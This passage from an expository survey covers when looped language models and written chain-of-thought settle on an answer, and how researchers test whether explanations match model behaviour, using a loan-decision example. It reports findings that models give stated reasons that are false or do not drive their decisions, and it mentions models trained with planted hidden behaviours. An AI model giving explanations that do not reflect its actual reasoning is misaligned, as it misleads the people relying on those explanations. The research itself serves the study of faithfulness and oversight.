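| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 61–83% | 2–4 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 83–92% | 1–2 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 73–90% | 2–3 |
| Parcae | 8 | 85–90% | 2–3 |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 83–93% | 1–2 |
| LoopUS | 20 | 29–36% | 2 |
| Huginn | 16 | 28–42% | 8–11 |

In six of the eight models, the top choice was final after one loop for 76–89% of tokens, averaged over the four sets. LoopUS needed a second loop, and only Huginn's top choices settled gradually. In those six models, 73–88% of the total change in the output probabilities came after the top choice was final. The later loops mostly raised the probability of that choice.

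These percentages treat all tokens equally. Many tokens are easy to predict from grammar or from the words just before them, and these probably account for much of the early agreement. If a bank's model writes a paragraph about an applicant, the important token is "approve" or "refuse", and an average over the paragraph does not show when that token settled. The results also don't show that a single loop would be enough. Olszowiec and colleagues generated every answer with all the loops and then examined the earlier ones. If they had stopped after one loop, a wrong token could have affected everything written after it.

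A decision that looks final at the end of a run could also change if the run continued. Huginn's training used 32 loops on average, but this study ran it for 16. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, ran it for 32 on two sets of 128 multiple-choice questions. Between loops 16 and 32, the preferred answer changed on 20 questions in one set and 29 in the other, all of which a 16-loop study would have recorded as decided.

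Luo and Yu also explain how scores can keep changing without affecting the answer. Suppose approval leads refusal by 1.0 and referral to a manager by 1.5. The remaining loops add 2.0 to the score for approval, 2.3 to refusal and 1.8 to referral. Each score rises by more than 1.0, but the gap between any two options changes by at most 2.3 − 1.8 = 0.5, so approval stays ahead. They prove that the leading option stays ahead whenever its lead exceeds this difference between the largest and smallest changes. The test requires the changes that later loops will make, so it can be used to explain a finished run but not to decide when to stop.

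### Exit gates stop late

Ouro and LoopUS have a learned exit gate, which gives a probability of stopping after each loop. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded when this probability rose above 0.5 and stayed there. In the Ouro models, this took 4.7 to 5.9 loops on average, which was 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the model's top choice had stopped changing. In LoopUS, it took an average of 18.7 out of 20 loops, which was 16.6 loops after the top choice had stopped changing.

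Some delay is unavoidable because a gate has to act before the later loops have run, while a researcher can see afterwards that the top choice never changed again. The Ouro models also ran for six loops after training with four, so their gates operated partly outside the range they were trained for.

A simpler rule can work about as well as a gate. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, compared Ouro's gates with rules such as stopping when the state barely changes. They tested two models on six benchmarks, choosing the thresholds on separate questions. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the 12 comparisons and used fewer loops in seven, though most differences in accuracy were small. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, the smaller Ouro model averaged 3.94 loops with the gate and 3.13 with the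 simple rule, while the larger model averaged 2.93 with the gate and 3.69 with the rule. Accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points in each case, so the loop counts reflect the stopping rule more than the questions.

### Extra loops can make predictions worse

Olszowiec and colleagues measured accuracy after each loop by having the models predict the next token of the prompts, where the correct token is known. The base Ouro models were most accurate after three or four loops, close to the four used in training. With six loops, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 58.0%.

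The Thinking versions usually did best after one or two loops. In the smaller version, the later loops corrected 7.0% of tokens but introduced errors in 9.1% that had been right after the first loop. Its confidence also became a worse guide to its accuracy. Huginn improved from 45% to 62% and never got noticeably worse. Parcae and Rec-OLMo gained a little in the first few loops and then stayed level.

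Predicting the words of a question is a different task from answering it, so these results do not show that the Thinking models reason worse with more loops. Luo and Yu provide more direct evidence from Huginn's multiple-choice answers. Between loop 4 and loop 32 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 24 answers went from wrong to right, 7 from right to wrong and 30 from one wrong option to another. On a set of science questions, 23 became right and 27 became wrong. Huginn's final accuracy on that set was 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of those changes may have been close to random.

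A model can also reach a correct prediction and then lose it in later loops. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which extra loops moved a prediction away from a correct token. In the study by Olszowiec and colleagues, 3–11% of prompt tokens were predicted correctly after some earlier loop but not after the last. A majority vote over all the loops never did better than the best single loop.

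### Do more iterations mean a harder case?

A high count may mean that a case was difficult or that the model was unsure. The best evidence for this comes from small models trained on one kind of problem. In Graves's addition task, the most efficient networks used about one extra step for each extra digit. Popescu and colleagues trained small looped models on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations, and the models stayed uncertain for more loops when an expression had more operations.

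Even in such models, whether harder inputs take more steps depends on training. In Graves's parity task, steps increased with difficulty at intermediate time penalties, but at high penalties they stayed roughly constant while errors increased. In a task built from logic operations, some networks took more than ten steps on the easiest inputs, which had a single operation.

A model can also be highly uncertain without taking extra steps. Graves trained a network to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. The network took extra steps at spaces and punctuation, but not on identification numbers, where its uncertainty was high. More computation cannot help to predict an arbitrary number, so training did not favor extra steps there. A low count on a loan application could likewise mean either that the case is clear or that further computation would not help.

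General language models show little sign of working longer on harder problems. Olszowiec and colleagues compared mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. Between the easiest and hardest levels, the number of changes in the top choice per token differed by less than 0.08, and the share of settled tokens differed by less than three percentage points. The one exception was Huginn on simple arithmetic, where the top choice changed about 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers.

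Ordinary transformers give a similar result. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models did not use deeper layers for harder mathematics or for questions that require more steps of inference. The second half of the layers mostly refined the prediction for the current token. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found that models did not use significantly more depth on harder problems. Gupta and colleagues found that "the" settles before a noun does, but they compared tokens within a text rather than whole problems, so the findings are compatible.

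A count can still be useful if the bank checks it against outcomes. The bank could fix the model, the stopping rule and the maximum number of loops, then test whether the model is wrong more often on applications that settle late, as Baldock and colleagues found with images. If so, the bank could send those applications to a person. It would need to do the same check before treating applications that settle early as safe, since some images settled early on the wrong answer.

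Knowing that refusal overtook approval in loop 3 also does not identify which feature led the model to refuse. In the boosting example, round 2 corresponded to a rule about debt, but a looped model applies the same weights in every loop. Olszowiec and colleagues found that its attention heads, the parts that select which earlier tokens to use, kept the same roles from loop to loop.

The eight looped models have about 1 to 3.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading language models, and larger looped models may use their loops differently. Counting loops per token may also miss some of the extra computation, because a model that writes out its reasoning can use more computation on a hard problem by writing more tokens, even if every token gets the same number of loops.

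## When written reasoning settles on its answer

A language model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so researchers can interrupt the reasoning and ask for the answer early. Each reasoning step counts as one iteration, and in most of this research a step is one sentence. Suppose a bank's model writes twelve sentences about a loan applicant. If it would approve the loan when interrupted after the second sentence, but refuse it after the third and every later one, the third sentence is the decision iteration. Tests of faithfulness separately address whether the reasons in those sentences are true.

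### Forced answer completion

The usual method is forced answer completion, which has four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer in full.
2. Software cuts the reasoning after one of the sentences. It adds the marker that normally ends the reasoning, then the opening words of an answer, such as "The final answer is".
3. The model completes the answer.
4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 for every sentence, and once more with no reasoning at all.

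The resulting list of answers is an answer trajectory. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, define several measures on it. Suppose a model writes six sentences about a multiple-choice question, and its trajectory is

C, C, B, C, D, D, D

The first C is its answer without any reasoning, and the last D is its answer after all six sentences.

- An answer switch is any change from one answer to the next. This trajectory has three: C to B, B to C, and C to D.
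- A transient flip is a departure from an answer that lasts at most three steps before the model returns to it. The single B is a transient flip.
- The last switch is the change after which the answer stays the same. Here it is the change from C to D, which comes with the fourth sentence. The fifth and sixth sentences made no difference to the answer.

Brief flips may be noise, so Datta and colleagues also smooth the trajectories by accepting a new answer only after it has appeared several times in a row. If two appearances are enough, the example becomes C, C, C, C, C, D, D. This removes the B and leaves only one switch, but the change to D now appears one sentence late.

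### How often the answer changes

Datta and colleagues applied the method to 3,500 queries of four kinds, mainly with Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The answer changed in only 32% of queries. On average, the model wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. Both figures vary widely between tasks, as the smoothed results show.

| Task | Queries in which the answer changed | Average tokens after the last switch |
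|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 1.2% | 856 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33.0% | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 107 |
| Problems with a numerical answer | 76.5% | 1,193 |

The token counts appear to cover only queries where the answer changed. If so, the figure for choosing a tool comes from about 12 queries out of 1,000. The overall figure of 760 is close to the simple average of the four rows, so those dozen queries may have a quarter of the weight in it. The figures for multiple-choice and numerical questions come from hundreds of queries each and are more reliable.

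An answer that never changes may still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the answer stayed the same throughout reasoning in 49% of cases, but accuracy was only 5%. A model may also need its reasoning even if its answer rarely changes. When Datta and colleagues removed all of Qwen3-4B's reasoning, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and by 60 on the numerical problems.

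### The commitment boundary

A trajectory of answers doesn't show the model's confidence in each one, so *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) also records that confidence at every cut, using the probability of the answer's first token. The paper defines the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises confidence the most. If confidence is 0.10 without reasoning and then 0.15, 0.12, 0.90 and 0.93 after successive sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, which raises confidence by 0.78.

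When gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, solved competition mathematics problems, one sentence of its reasoning usually took it from no firm answer to its final one. The largest rise in its confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The size of that rise is better evidence of a sudden decision than its existence, because every piece of reasoning in which confidence goes up has a largest rise.

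Where that sentence fell depended more on the model than on the task. Across four benchmarks of mathematics, logic and science, Google's gemma-4-26B reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. A reader could not have found the boundary from the wording, since sentences that open with "wait" or "but", which suggest that the model is reconsidering, were about as common after it as before.

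Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b sometimes became confident of one answer and then abandoned it for another. Reasoning with such intermediate guesses averaged 688 tokens on the mathematics problems, compared with 306 when the model went straight to its final answer. When the model solved the same problem twice, most of the intermediate guesses were the same.

Scalena and colleagues then tested whether the text on each side of the boundary affects the answer. They took gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition and changed some of the numbers by 1 to 5. The next table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

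| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model received only the altered text up to the boundary in the first condition but the whole text, including the intact first part, in the second. However, if the first condition had kept the later text, the model could have copied the answer from it.

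Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the decision without influencing it. The test only partly supports this claim. Altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text still had some influence. A more cautious reading is that it seldom changes the answer when it is consistent with what came before, but can do so when it contains errors.

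### Why the two studies differ

Datta and colleagues found that reasoning usually left the answer unchanged, while Scalena and colleagues found a sharp change partway through. The results differ mainly because the two studies used different cases. Scalena and colleagues dropped every case that the model got right without reasoning and every case in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Datta and colleagues kept all of these cases. If a bank's model correctly refuses an applicant with or without reasoning, Datta and colleagues would count the case among their 68% of unchanged answers, but Scalena and colleagues would exclude it.

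The 32% estimates how often reasoning changes the answer at all. The boundary positions show when the answer changes, and only in cases where reasoning helped, so neither figure can be used to check the other.

The studies also define the moment of decision differently. Suppose the probability of approval is 0.05 without reasoning, then 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 after the first, second and third sentences, and refusal is the only alternative. The commitment boundary is the first sentence, because it brings the largest rise. The last switch comes at the second, when the preferred answer changes from refusal to approval. A model can appear to decide earlier or later depending on the definition, even when researchers cut the reasoning at the same points.

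### Commitment before the answer is written

Forced answer completion checks the answer only at the ends of sentences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, developed a theory that allows a measurement after every token, without ending the reasoning. For a yes-or-no question, they choose phrases that would count as each answer and calculate how probable the model finds them at that point. The measure is

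δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A positive δ favours yes and a negative δ favours no. If yes and no are the only options, the logistic function converts δ into the probability of yes, as it did with the loan model's score. A δ of 2 corresponds to about 88%.

The theory defines three quantities:

- The onset is the first token at which a reader could tell the answer from the text.
- The commitment time is the first token before the onset at which the model favours its eventual answer with δ at least 2 in size, provided that its preference doesn't flip afterwards.
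- The lead is the number of tokens between the commitment time and the onset.

Suppose δ is 0.5, −1.0, 1.2, 2.3 and 3.1 after each of the first five tokens, and the answer "yes" becomes readable at the sixth. The commitment time is token 4, where δ first reaches 2, so the lead is two tokens. δ is also positive after token 1, which favours "yes", but it is below 2 and turns negative after token 2.

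Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-4B on simple arithmetic, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model filled in a short template ending with its verdict. In the four main versions of the task, the lead averaged 17 to 31 tokens, and the verdict became readable after an average of 37 to 54 tokens. A stricter version, in which every verdict was readable by software, gave a shorter but still positive lead.

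The lead was longest on questions about whether one sum was larger than another. The model answered only 84% of these correctly. In eight of its wrong answers, it committed to the error an average of about 19 tokens before writing it. The measure therefore tracks the answer the model is going to give, correct or not.

The result also depends on which phrases the researcher chooses. A phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer phrases tend to score lower, and a different wording of "yes" can shift δ. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a preference among specified phrases. They do not claim that it is the model's belief, or that text written after the commitment time is irrelevant or untrue.

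### Evidence for a gradual build-up

Two later studies found that models committed to an answer more gradually than in a single jump. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-20b as an agent that moves through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each turn the model reasons in writing and then moves left, right, up or down. The researchers interrupted the reasoning for 1,276 of these decisions at up to 80 points each and made the model choose a move each time.

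The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and in the median decision it settled 49% of the way through the reasoning. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The rise was almost the same in text where the model had not yet mentioned a move as an option, so the model wasn't just repeating something it had written.

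An average can rise smoothly even if every decision is sudden. If ten decisions each jump from 0 to 1, but at ten different points, the average climbs in steps of 0.1. The six changes per decision are stronger evidence of a gradual process, though some may be brief flips, because Okcu and colleagues did not smooth the answers. When Datta and colleagues smoothed gpt-oss-20b's answers to numerical problems, the average number of switches fell from 13.8 to 2.7.

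They also found that the text could still redirect a fairly confident model. They added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was the correct move. When the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, the model switched to the suggested one every time. At 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases.

Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, studied puzzles with several correct solutions, any of which the prompt allowed. Each puzzle involved assigning five different values to five items, with a list of facts that ruled out some combinations. Hou and Tang cut the model's reasoning at every tenth of its length and let the model continue from each cut 16 times, rather than forcing an answer. They measured commitment as the share of continuations that ended in the original solution.

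For puzzles with four solutions, the median commitment first reached 90% after 40% of the reasoning for Qwen3-1.7B, 50% for OLMo-3.1-32B and 80% for gpt-oss-20b. For puzzles with six solutions, the figures were 70%, 70% and 80%. Commitment built up over much of the reasoning, but it also rose noticeably when the model first tried out a value, for example by writing "Suppose E4 = V2". From the cut before this point to the cut after it, commitment rose by 11 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 18 for OLMo and 44 for Qwen.

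This was an exploratory analysis of 24 puzzles per model, with one piece of reasoning per puzzle. Puzzles of this kind may also favour settling gradually, because a model can narrow down several correct solutions bit by bit, while a mathematics problem may have one calculation that produces the answer.

Four of the five studies tested gpt-oss-20b, and their results for that model differ considerably.

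| Study | Task | What counts as deciding | Share of reasoning before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | Mathematics, logic and science | Largest rise in confidence | 43–68% |
| Okcu and colleagues | Moves in a grid | Last change of preferred move | 49% |
| Datta and colleagues | Numerical problems | Last change of answer, after smoothing | About 72% |
| Hou and Tang | Puzzles with several solutions | 90% of continuations agree | 80% |

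Both the tasks and the definitions differ, so the table can't separate their effects. It does show that "the model had decided halfway through" is incomplete without the task and the definition, just as a solver's iteration count is incomplete without its tolerance.

All five studies used small or mid-sized open models, the largest with about 32 billion parameters. The strongest current models are closed, so outside researchers can't examine their internal activity. These models also work on much longer tasks. Scalena and colleagues point out that a long task involving tools may have no single final answer, in which case there may be no commitment boundary to find.

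### Does forcing an answer change the result?

A model forced to answer after two sentences of reasoning may give a guess it would never have given on its own. That answer may then reflect how the model responds to the interruption rather than the state of its reasoning. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the words they add push the model to commit when it might have continued to deliberate, so their findings concern the answer it would give if forced at that moment.

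When Okcu and colleagues inserted a neutral sentence into the reasoning, the preferred move changed in 9.6% of cases. Some switches in an answer trajectory may therefore come from small differences in the text rather than a real change in the model's preference.

Okcu and colleagues found that the forced move at the last cut matched the move the model actually made in all 1,276 decisions, so the forcing words do not regularly distort a finished decision. This is weaker evidence about early cuts, where the model has had less time to reason and a distortion would matter most.

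Hou and Tang's method avoids the objection because the model finishes its reasoning normally. However, it measures whether the outcome is predictable, while forced answer completion measures whether the answer is already available. Suppose a model can reliably multiply 17 by 24 if it writes out the steps. Every continuation from the first sentence will end in 408, so the continuation test will show full commitment from the start. But an answer forced after the first sentence may well be wrong, because the model hasn't done the multiplication yet.

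The continuation test is therefore most informative when several outcomes are possible, as in Hou and Tang's puzzles. It also requires some randomness in the model's choice of words. A model that always writes the most probable next token will reproduce the rest of its original text wherever that text is cut, so all the continuations will agree. As Zhang and colleagues explain, this agreement doesn't show when the model settled on its answer.

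Despite this objection, forced answer completion directly measures what answer a user would receive if the reasoning stopped at a given point. It is less reliable for identifying when the model decides if its reasoning is not interrupted. A claim that the model had already decided by a given point would be stronger if forced answers and free continuations both supported it.

### Stopping the reasoning early

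Once the answer has settled, generating the remaining tokens takes time and money without changing it. But the last change of answer can be identified only after the reasoning has ended, so an early-stopping rule has to predict whether the answer will change again. The exit gates of looped models make a similar prediction when they decide whether to run another loop.

Datta and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal activity after each sentence whether the current answer matches the final one. The reasoning stops when the estimate passes a threshold. On multiple-choice questions, the probe saved 483 tokens per query (38%) and lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. On numerical problems, it saved 836 tokens (41%) and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Stopping at random on the numerical problems saved a similar number of tokens (952)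 but lowered accuracy by 22 points, so the probe was detecting something about the state of the reasoning.

A single probe trained on all four tasks did about as well overall. On the multiple-choice questions, it saved 533 tokens and lost 2.0 points. It did worse on the numerical problems, where it saved 861 tokens but lost 7.7 points. A more cautious threshold saved 502 tokens on those problems and lost only 1.3 points.

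Scalena and colleagues trained a similar probe for gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems. Stopping when the probe first indicated a final answer saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the model's accuracy. Waiting for five such indications in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. The probe worked unevenly on other subjects. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% even though the rule saved only 6% of the tokens. Scalena and colleagues warn that such losses may be unacceptable in medicine, law and other settings where individual answers matter.

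If a bank stops its model's reasoning early and accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, 1,000 applications will produce 20 fewer correct decisions. More than 20 applicants may be affected, because some decisions will change from wrong to right and partly offset the losses. The bank can't identify the affected applicants for certain without letting the model finish, because their outcomes would have changed late in the reasoning.

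## Tests of whether an explanation matches the model

Even if an applicant knows that a model settled on refusal in the third sentence of its reasoning, that sentence may not give the real reason. Feature attributions may not reflect the real reason either. A counterfactual can be checked just by running it through the model, but attributions and written reasons need other tests.

### Why a convincing explanation can be false

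Suppose Bank A's model refuses applicants who owe too much, and Bank B's refuses applicants who have just changed jobs. Both would refuse someone with a large debt and a new job. If both banks' letters say "You owe too much", the explanation sounds equally sensible in each, but it is true only of Bank A. No one could tell this from the letters alone, because the difference is in the models.

Language models make false explanations especially easy to produce. They have learned from human writing how people justify decisions, so they can write a typical reason for refusing a loan whether or not that reason affected the refusal. Developers can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

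A test therefore has to change the model or its input and compare the result with what the explanation implies. Cutting the applicant's debt would be enough here, because Bank A would then approve the application and Bank B would still refuse it.

### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple test, called a sanity check, for explanations of image classifiers. A researcher replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and runs the explanation method again. The explanation should change because the model has lost what it learned.

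In the loan model, the weights 0.8 and −1.0 give contributions of +2.4 for an income of 3 and −2.0 for a debt of 2. Replacing the weights with random values of −0.3 and 0.6 changes the contributions to −0.9 and +1.2. A method that still reported +2.4 and −2.0 could not be describing the model. Some of the image methods failed in roughly this way, with highlighted pictures that hardly changed, apparently because they mostly traced edges, which are in the image whatever the weights are.

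The check can rule out a method but can't show that one is right. A method that got every sign wrong would report −2.4 and +2.0 for the trained model, then +0.9 and −1.2 for the random one. It would pass because its output depends on the weights, even though it is wrong both times. More recent tests mostly change the input rather than the weights.

### Deleting the features called important

If certain words led to a decision, deleting them should make the decision less likely. Two scores from 2020 measure this. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the decision's probability after deleting the top-ranked words in the explanation, and sufficiency is the fall after deleting everything else. Suppose a model refuses an application with probability 0.95. If the probability is 0.40 without the top-ranked words and 0.90 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good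 explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency scores.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) applied these scores to fast decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass instead of writing text. The 100 test inputs were questions about whether one sentence follows from another and invented notes about emergency patients. For six decision models, deleting the words that KernelSHAP ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.48 to 0.60, averaged over several amounts of deletion.

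KernelSHAP did clearly better on these tests than leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time and records the drop in the model's output. But leave-one-out selected more of the words a doctor would expect. For one small model, 55% of leave-one-out's top words in the patient notes came from sentences about real symptoms, compared with 48% for KernelSHAP.

In deletion tests, a text with missing words may not look like anything the model saw in training, so the probability can fall because the text is odd rather than because the words mattered. In some of Delaunay's tests, the model was more confident about the top-ranked words alone than about the full note. Researchers can retrain the model on shortened texts, but then they are testing a different model. They can also have a language model rewrite each text fluently without the deleted words, which takes extra computation and may introduce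 other changes.

The tests also favour methods that work by deletion, such as LIME and KernelSHAP. Delaunay compared a version of KernelSHAP that explains the probability with one that explains the logit. Each version did slightly better on the six decision models when the test used the same scale as the explanation, but the differences were not statistically significant.

### When explanation methods disagree

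One of Delaunay's notes describes a 31-year-old man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, which are signs of a stroke. The model gave a 98.7% probability that he needed immediate care. Four explanations of that decision ranked these words highest:

| Method | Top five words |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | minutes, droop, glasses, arrived, insistence |
| LIME | droop, slurred, sudden, speech, ambulance |
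| KernelSHAP on the probability | slurred, ambulance, sudden, emergency, droop |
| KernelSHAP on the logit | droop, slurred, sudden, ambulance, emergency |

Only "droop" is in all four lists. "Glasses" comes from a remark that the patient wears them for reading.

Explanation methods can give different scores to the same features for the same decision, which researchers call the disagreement problem. This does not always mean that a method is wrong. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has a large debt or a recent default, and an applicant has both. If only one is removed, the bank still refuses, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. Shapley values, which KernelSHAP estimates, average each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. Whichever of the two is added first produces the refusal, and each comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.5. Both results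 are correct because leave-one-out measures whether each feature was necessary, while Shapley values divide the credit for the refusal.

The stroke symptoms were redundant in the same way. No single deletion lowered the probability by even 0.01, so leave-one-out was ranking tiny differences.

Delaunay tested which methods identify the words behind a decision by giving the models rules with a known answer, such as treating any note that contains the code word "saffron" as an emergency. With one code word, every method found it at least 95% of the time. When either of two code words was enough, precision fell to 64% for leave-one-out and 74% for LIME, but stayed at 97% or more for KernelSHAP. These figures cover only cases in which the model obeyed the rule, and most real decisions have much more complex reasons than a code word.

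Agreement between methods doesn't prove that an explanation matches the model either. SHAP and Integrated Gradients could give income the same score, and by the impossibility theorem, both could still be misleading about the effect of a higher income.

### Predicting the model's other decisions

Someone who understands why a bank refused one applicant should be better at predicting its decision on a similar one. Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation makes such predictions possible.

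Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured it for explanations that language models gave of their own decisions. A second model, the predictor, saw a case, the first model's decision and a slightly different case. It guessed the decision on the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

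(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11% to 37%.

These averages include some very bad explanations. For 5–15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue into four men or make it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it made the car swerve into the men.

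An explanation might also help merely because it is sensible, even if it reveals nothing about the particular model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, on scores of 30–36%, so the replacements provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues see the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions.

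Explanations may help human predictors less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some volunteers abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. The study was small and GPT-4 is an old model, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is a reason not to judge explanations by how much people feel they understand.

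#### Tools that read a model's internal activity

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested explanations on unexpected behaviour in real conversations. Their software finds an odd response, edits the prompt and samples new responses to see which edits change the behaviour. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When they were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30.

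Karvonen and colleagues then asked a stronger model to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of three tools that describe a model's internal activity than with the conversation alone. The descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour but seldom connected them. For one tool, an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour appeared in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. All three tools had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to have a hidden behaviour. Success at finding a planted behaviour may therefore be weak evidence that a tool can find naturally occurring ones.

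#### What an attribution leaves out

Delaunay's simulation test shows that an explanation may need to include how a rule combines code words. Four models had to predict how a small decision model would treat 55 notes with code-word rules, without seeing the rules. The difficult notes contained only some of the code words. An ordinary attribution gives two code words equal credit whether the rule requires either of them or both, so it isn't enough to predict the decisions on those notes.

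An interaction score can. If f is 1 when the model calls the case an emergency and 0 otherwise, the score for two code words is

f(both) − f(only one) − f(only the other) + f(neither)

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 under an "either" rule and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 under a "both" rule. With attributions alone, the largest predictor was right on 80% of the notes, the same as with no explanation. Adding the sign of the interaction raised this to 98%. On the ten notes that contained one code word of a "both" rule, the number it got right rose from zero to ten.

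A second predictor improved from 80% to 96%, but the other two gained little or nothing. A faithful explanation may therefore be useless to a reader who can't work out what it implies.

### Supplying the fact that was missing

Language models often justify rejecting an option by saying that something is missing. A researcher can easily test such a claim by supplying the missing fact and asking again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with six open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

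Each question came with several candidate answers and a short profile of each. The model chose one, then named a candidate it had ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacked. One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director died in 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the model kept its original choice.

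Rastogi also added each sentence to the profile of a third candidate that the model had not mentioned. If the missing fact affects the model's choices in general, adding it should help that candidate too. Repeating the question without any edit gave the same answer in all 1,264 cases, so any switch came from the edit.

The largest run had three parts. In the table, "25 to 7" means that in 25 cases only the first edit in that row moved the model's choice to the edited candidate, and in 7 cases only the second did. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for 12 comparisons.

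| Edits compared | Three models, four options | Three other models, four options | First three models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at the rejected candidate | 25 to 7* | 10 to 6 | 32 to 15 |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at the unmentioned candidate | 17 to 6 | 13 to 4 | 22 to 5* |
| Missing fact at the rejected or the unmentioned candidate | 34 to 18 | 15 to 18 | 51 to 25* |
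| Irrelevant sentence at the rejected or the unmentioned candidate | 19 to 9 | 11 to 9 | 36 to 9* |

In the main positive result, the two edits had different effects in 32 of about 380 cases. Only the missing fact changed the choice in 25 of these, and only the irrelevant sentence did in the other 7, an odds ratio of 3.57. The result remained significant when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. The effect is small in absolute terms, since the missing fact changed the choice just under 5 percentage points more often than the irrelevant sentence did.

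Rastogi designed the study to detect an effect at the unmentioned candidate. With four options, the result was 17 to 6, which was not significant after the correction. With six options, it was significant after the correction, but only because of one model, Mistral-7B.

The strongest result was that the same irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice much more often when added to the rejected candidate than when added to the unmentioned one. The rejected candidate is often the model's second choice, so perhaps any change to it can alter the decision. Without the irrelevant sentence as a comparison, researchers could have mistaken this effect for evidence that the stated reason mattered.

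Other differences between the sentences may have contributed. In the one-third of cases where the missing fact and the irrelevant sentence were most alike in fluency, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant. Adding a date can also change the correct answer when the question is about who died later, although the effect was larger for the other questions.

The software that read the models' answers also introduced errors. In 17% of the responses that Rastogi could check, it initially recorded the model's choice as a candidate the model had just rejected. Without the correction, the study would have reported six significant results instead of four.

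Even a clear effect would not show why the model made its original decision, because asking again produces a new decision, and a model can respond to a fact whose absence played no part in the first one. Reading the profiles provides simpler evidence. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the stated reason was false because the profile contained what it was said to lack.

### Asking a model to reverse its own decision

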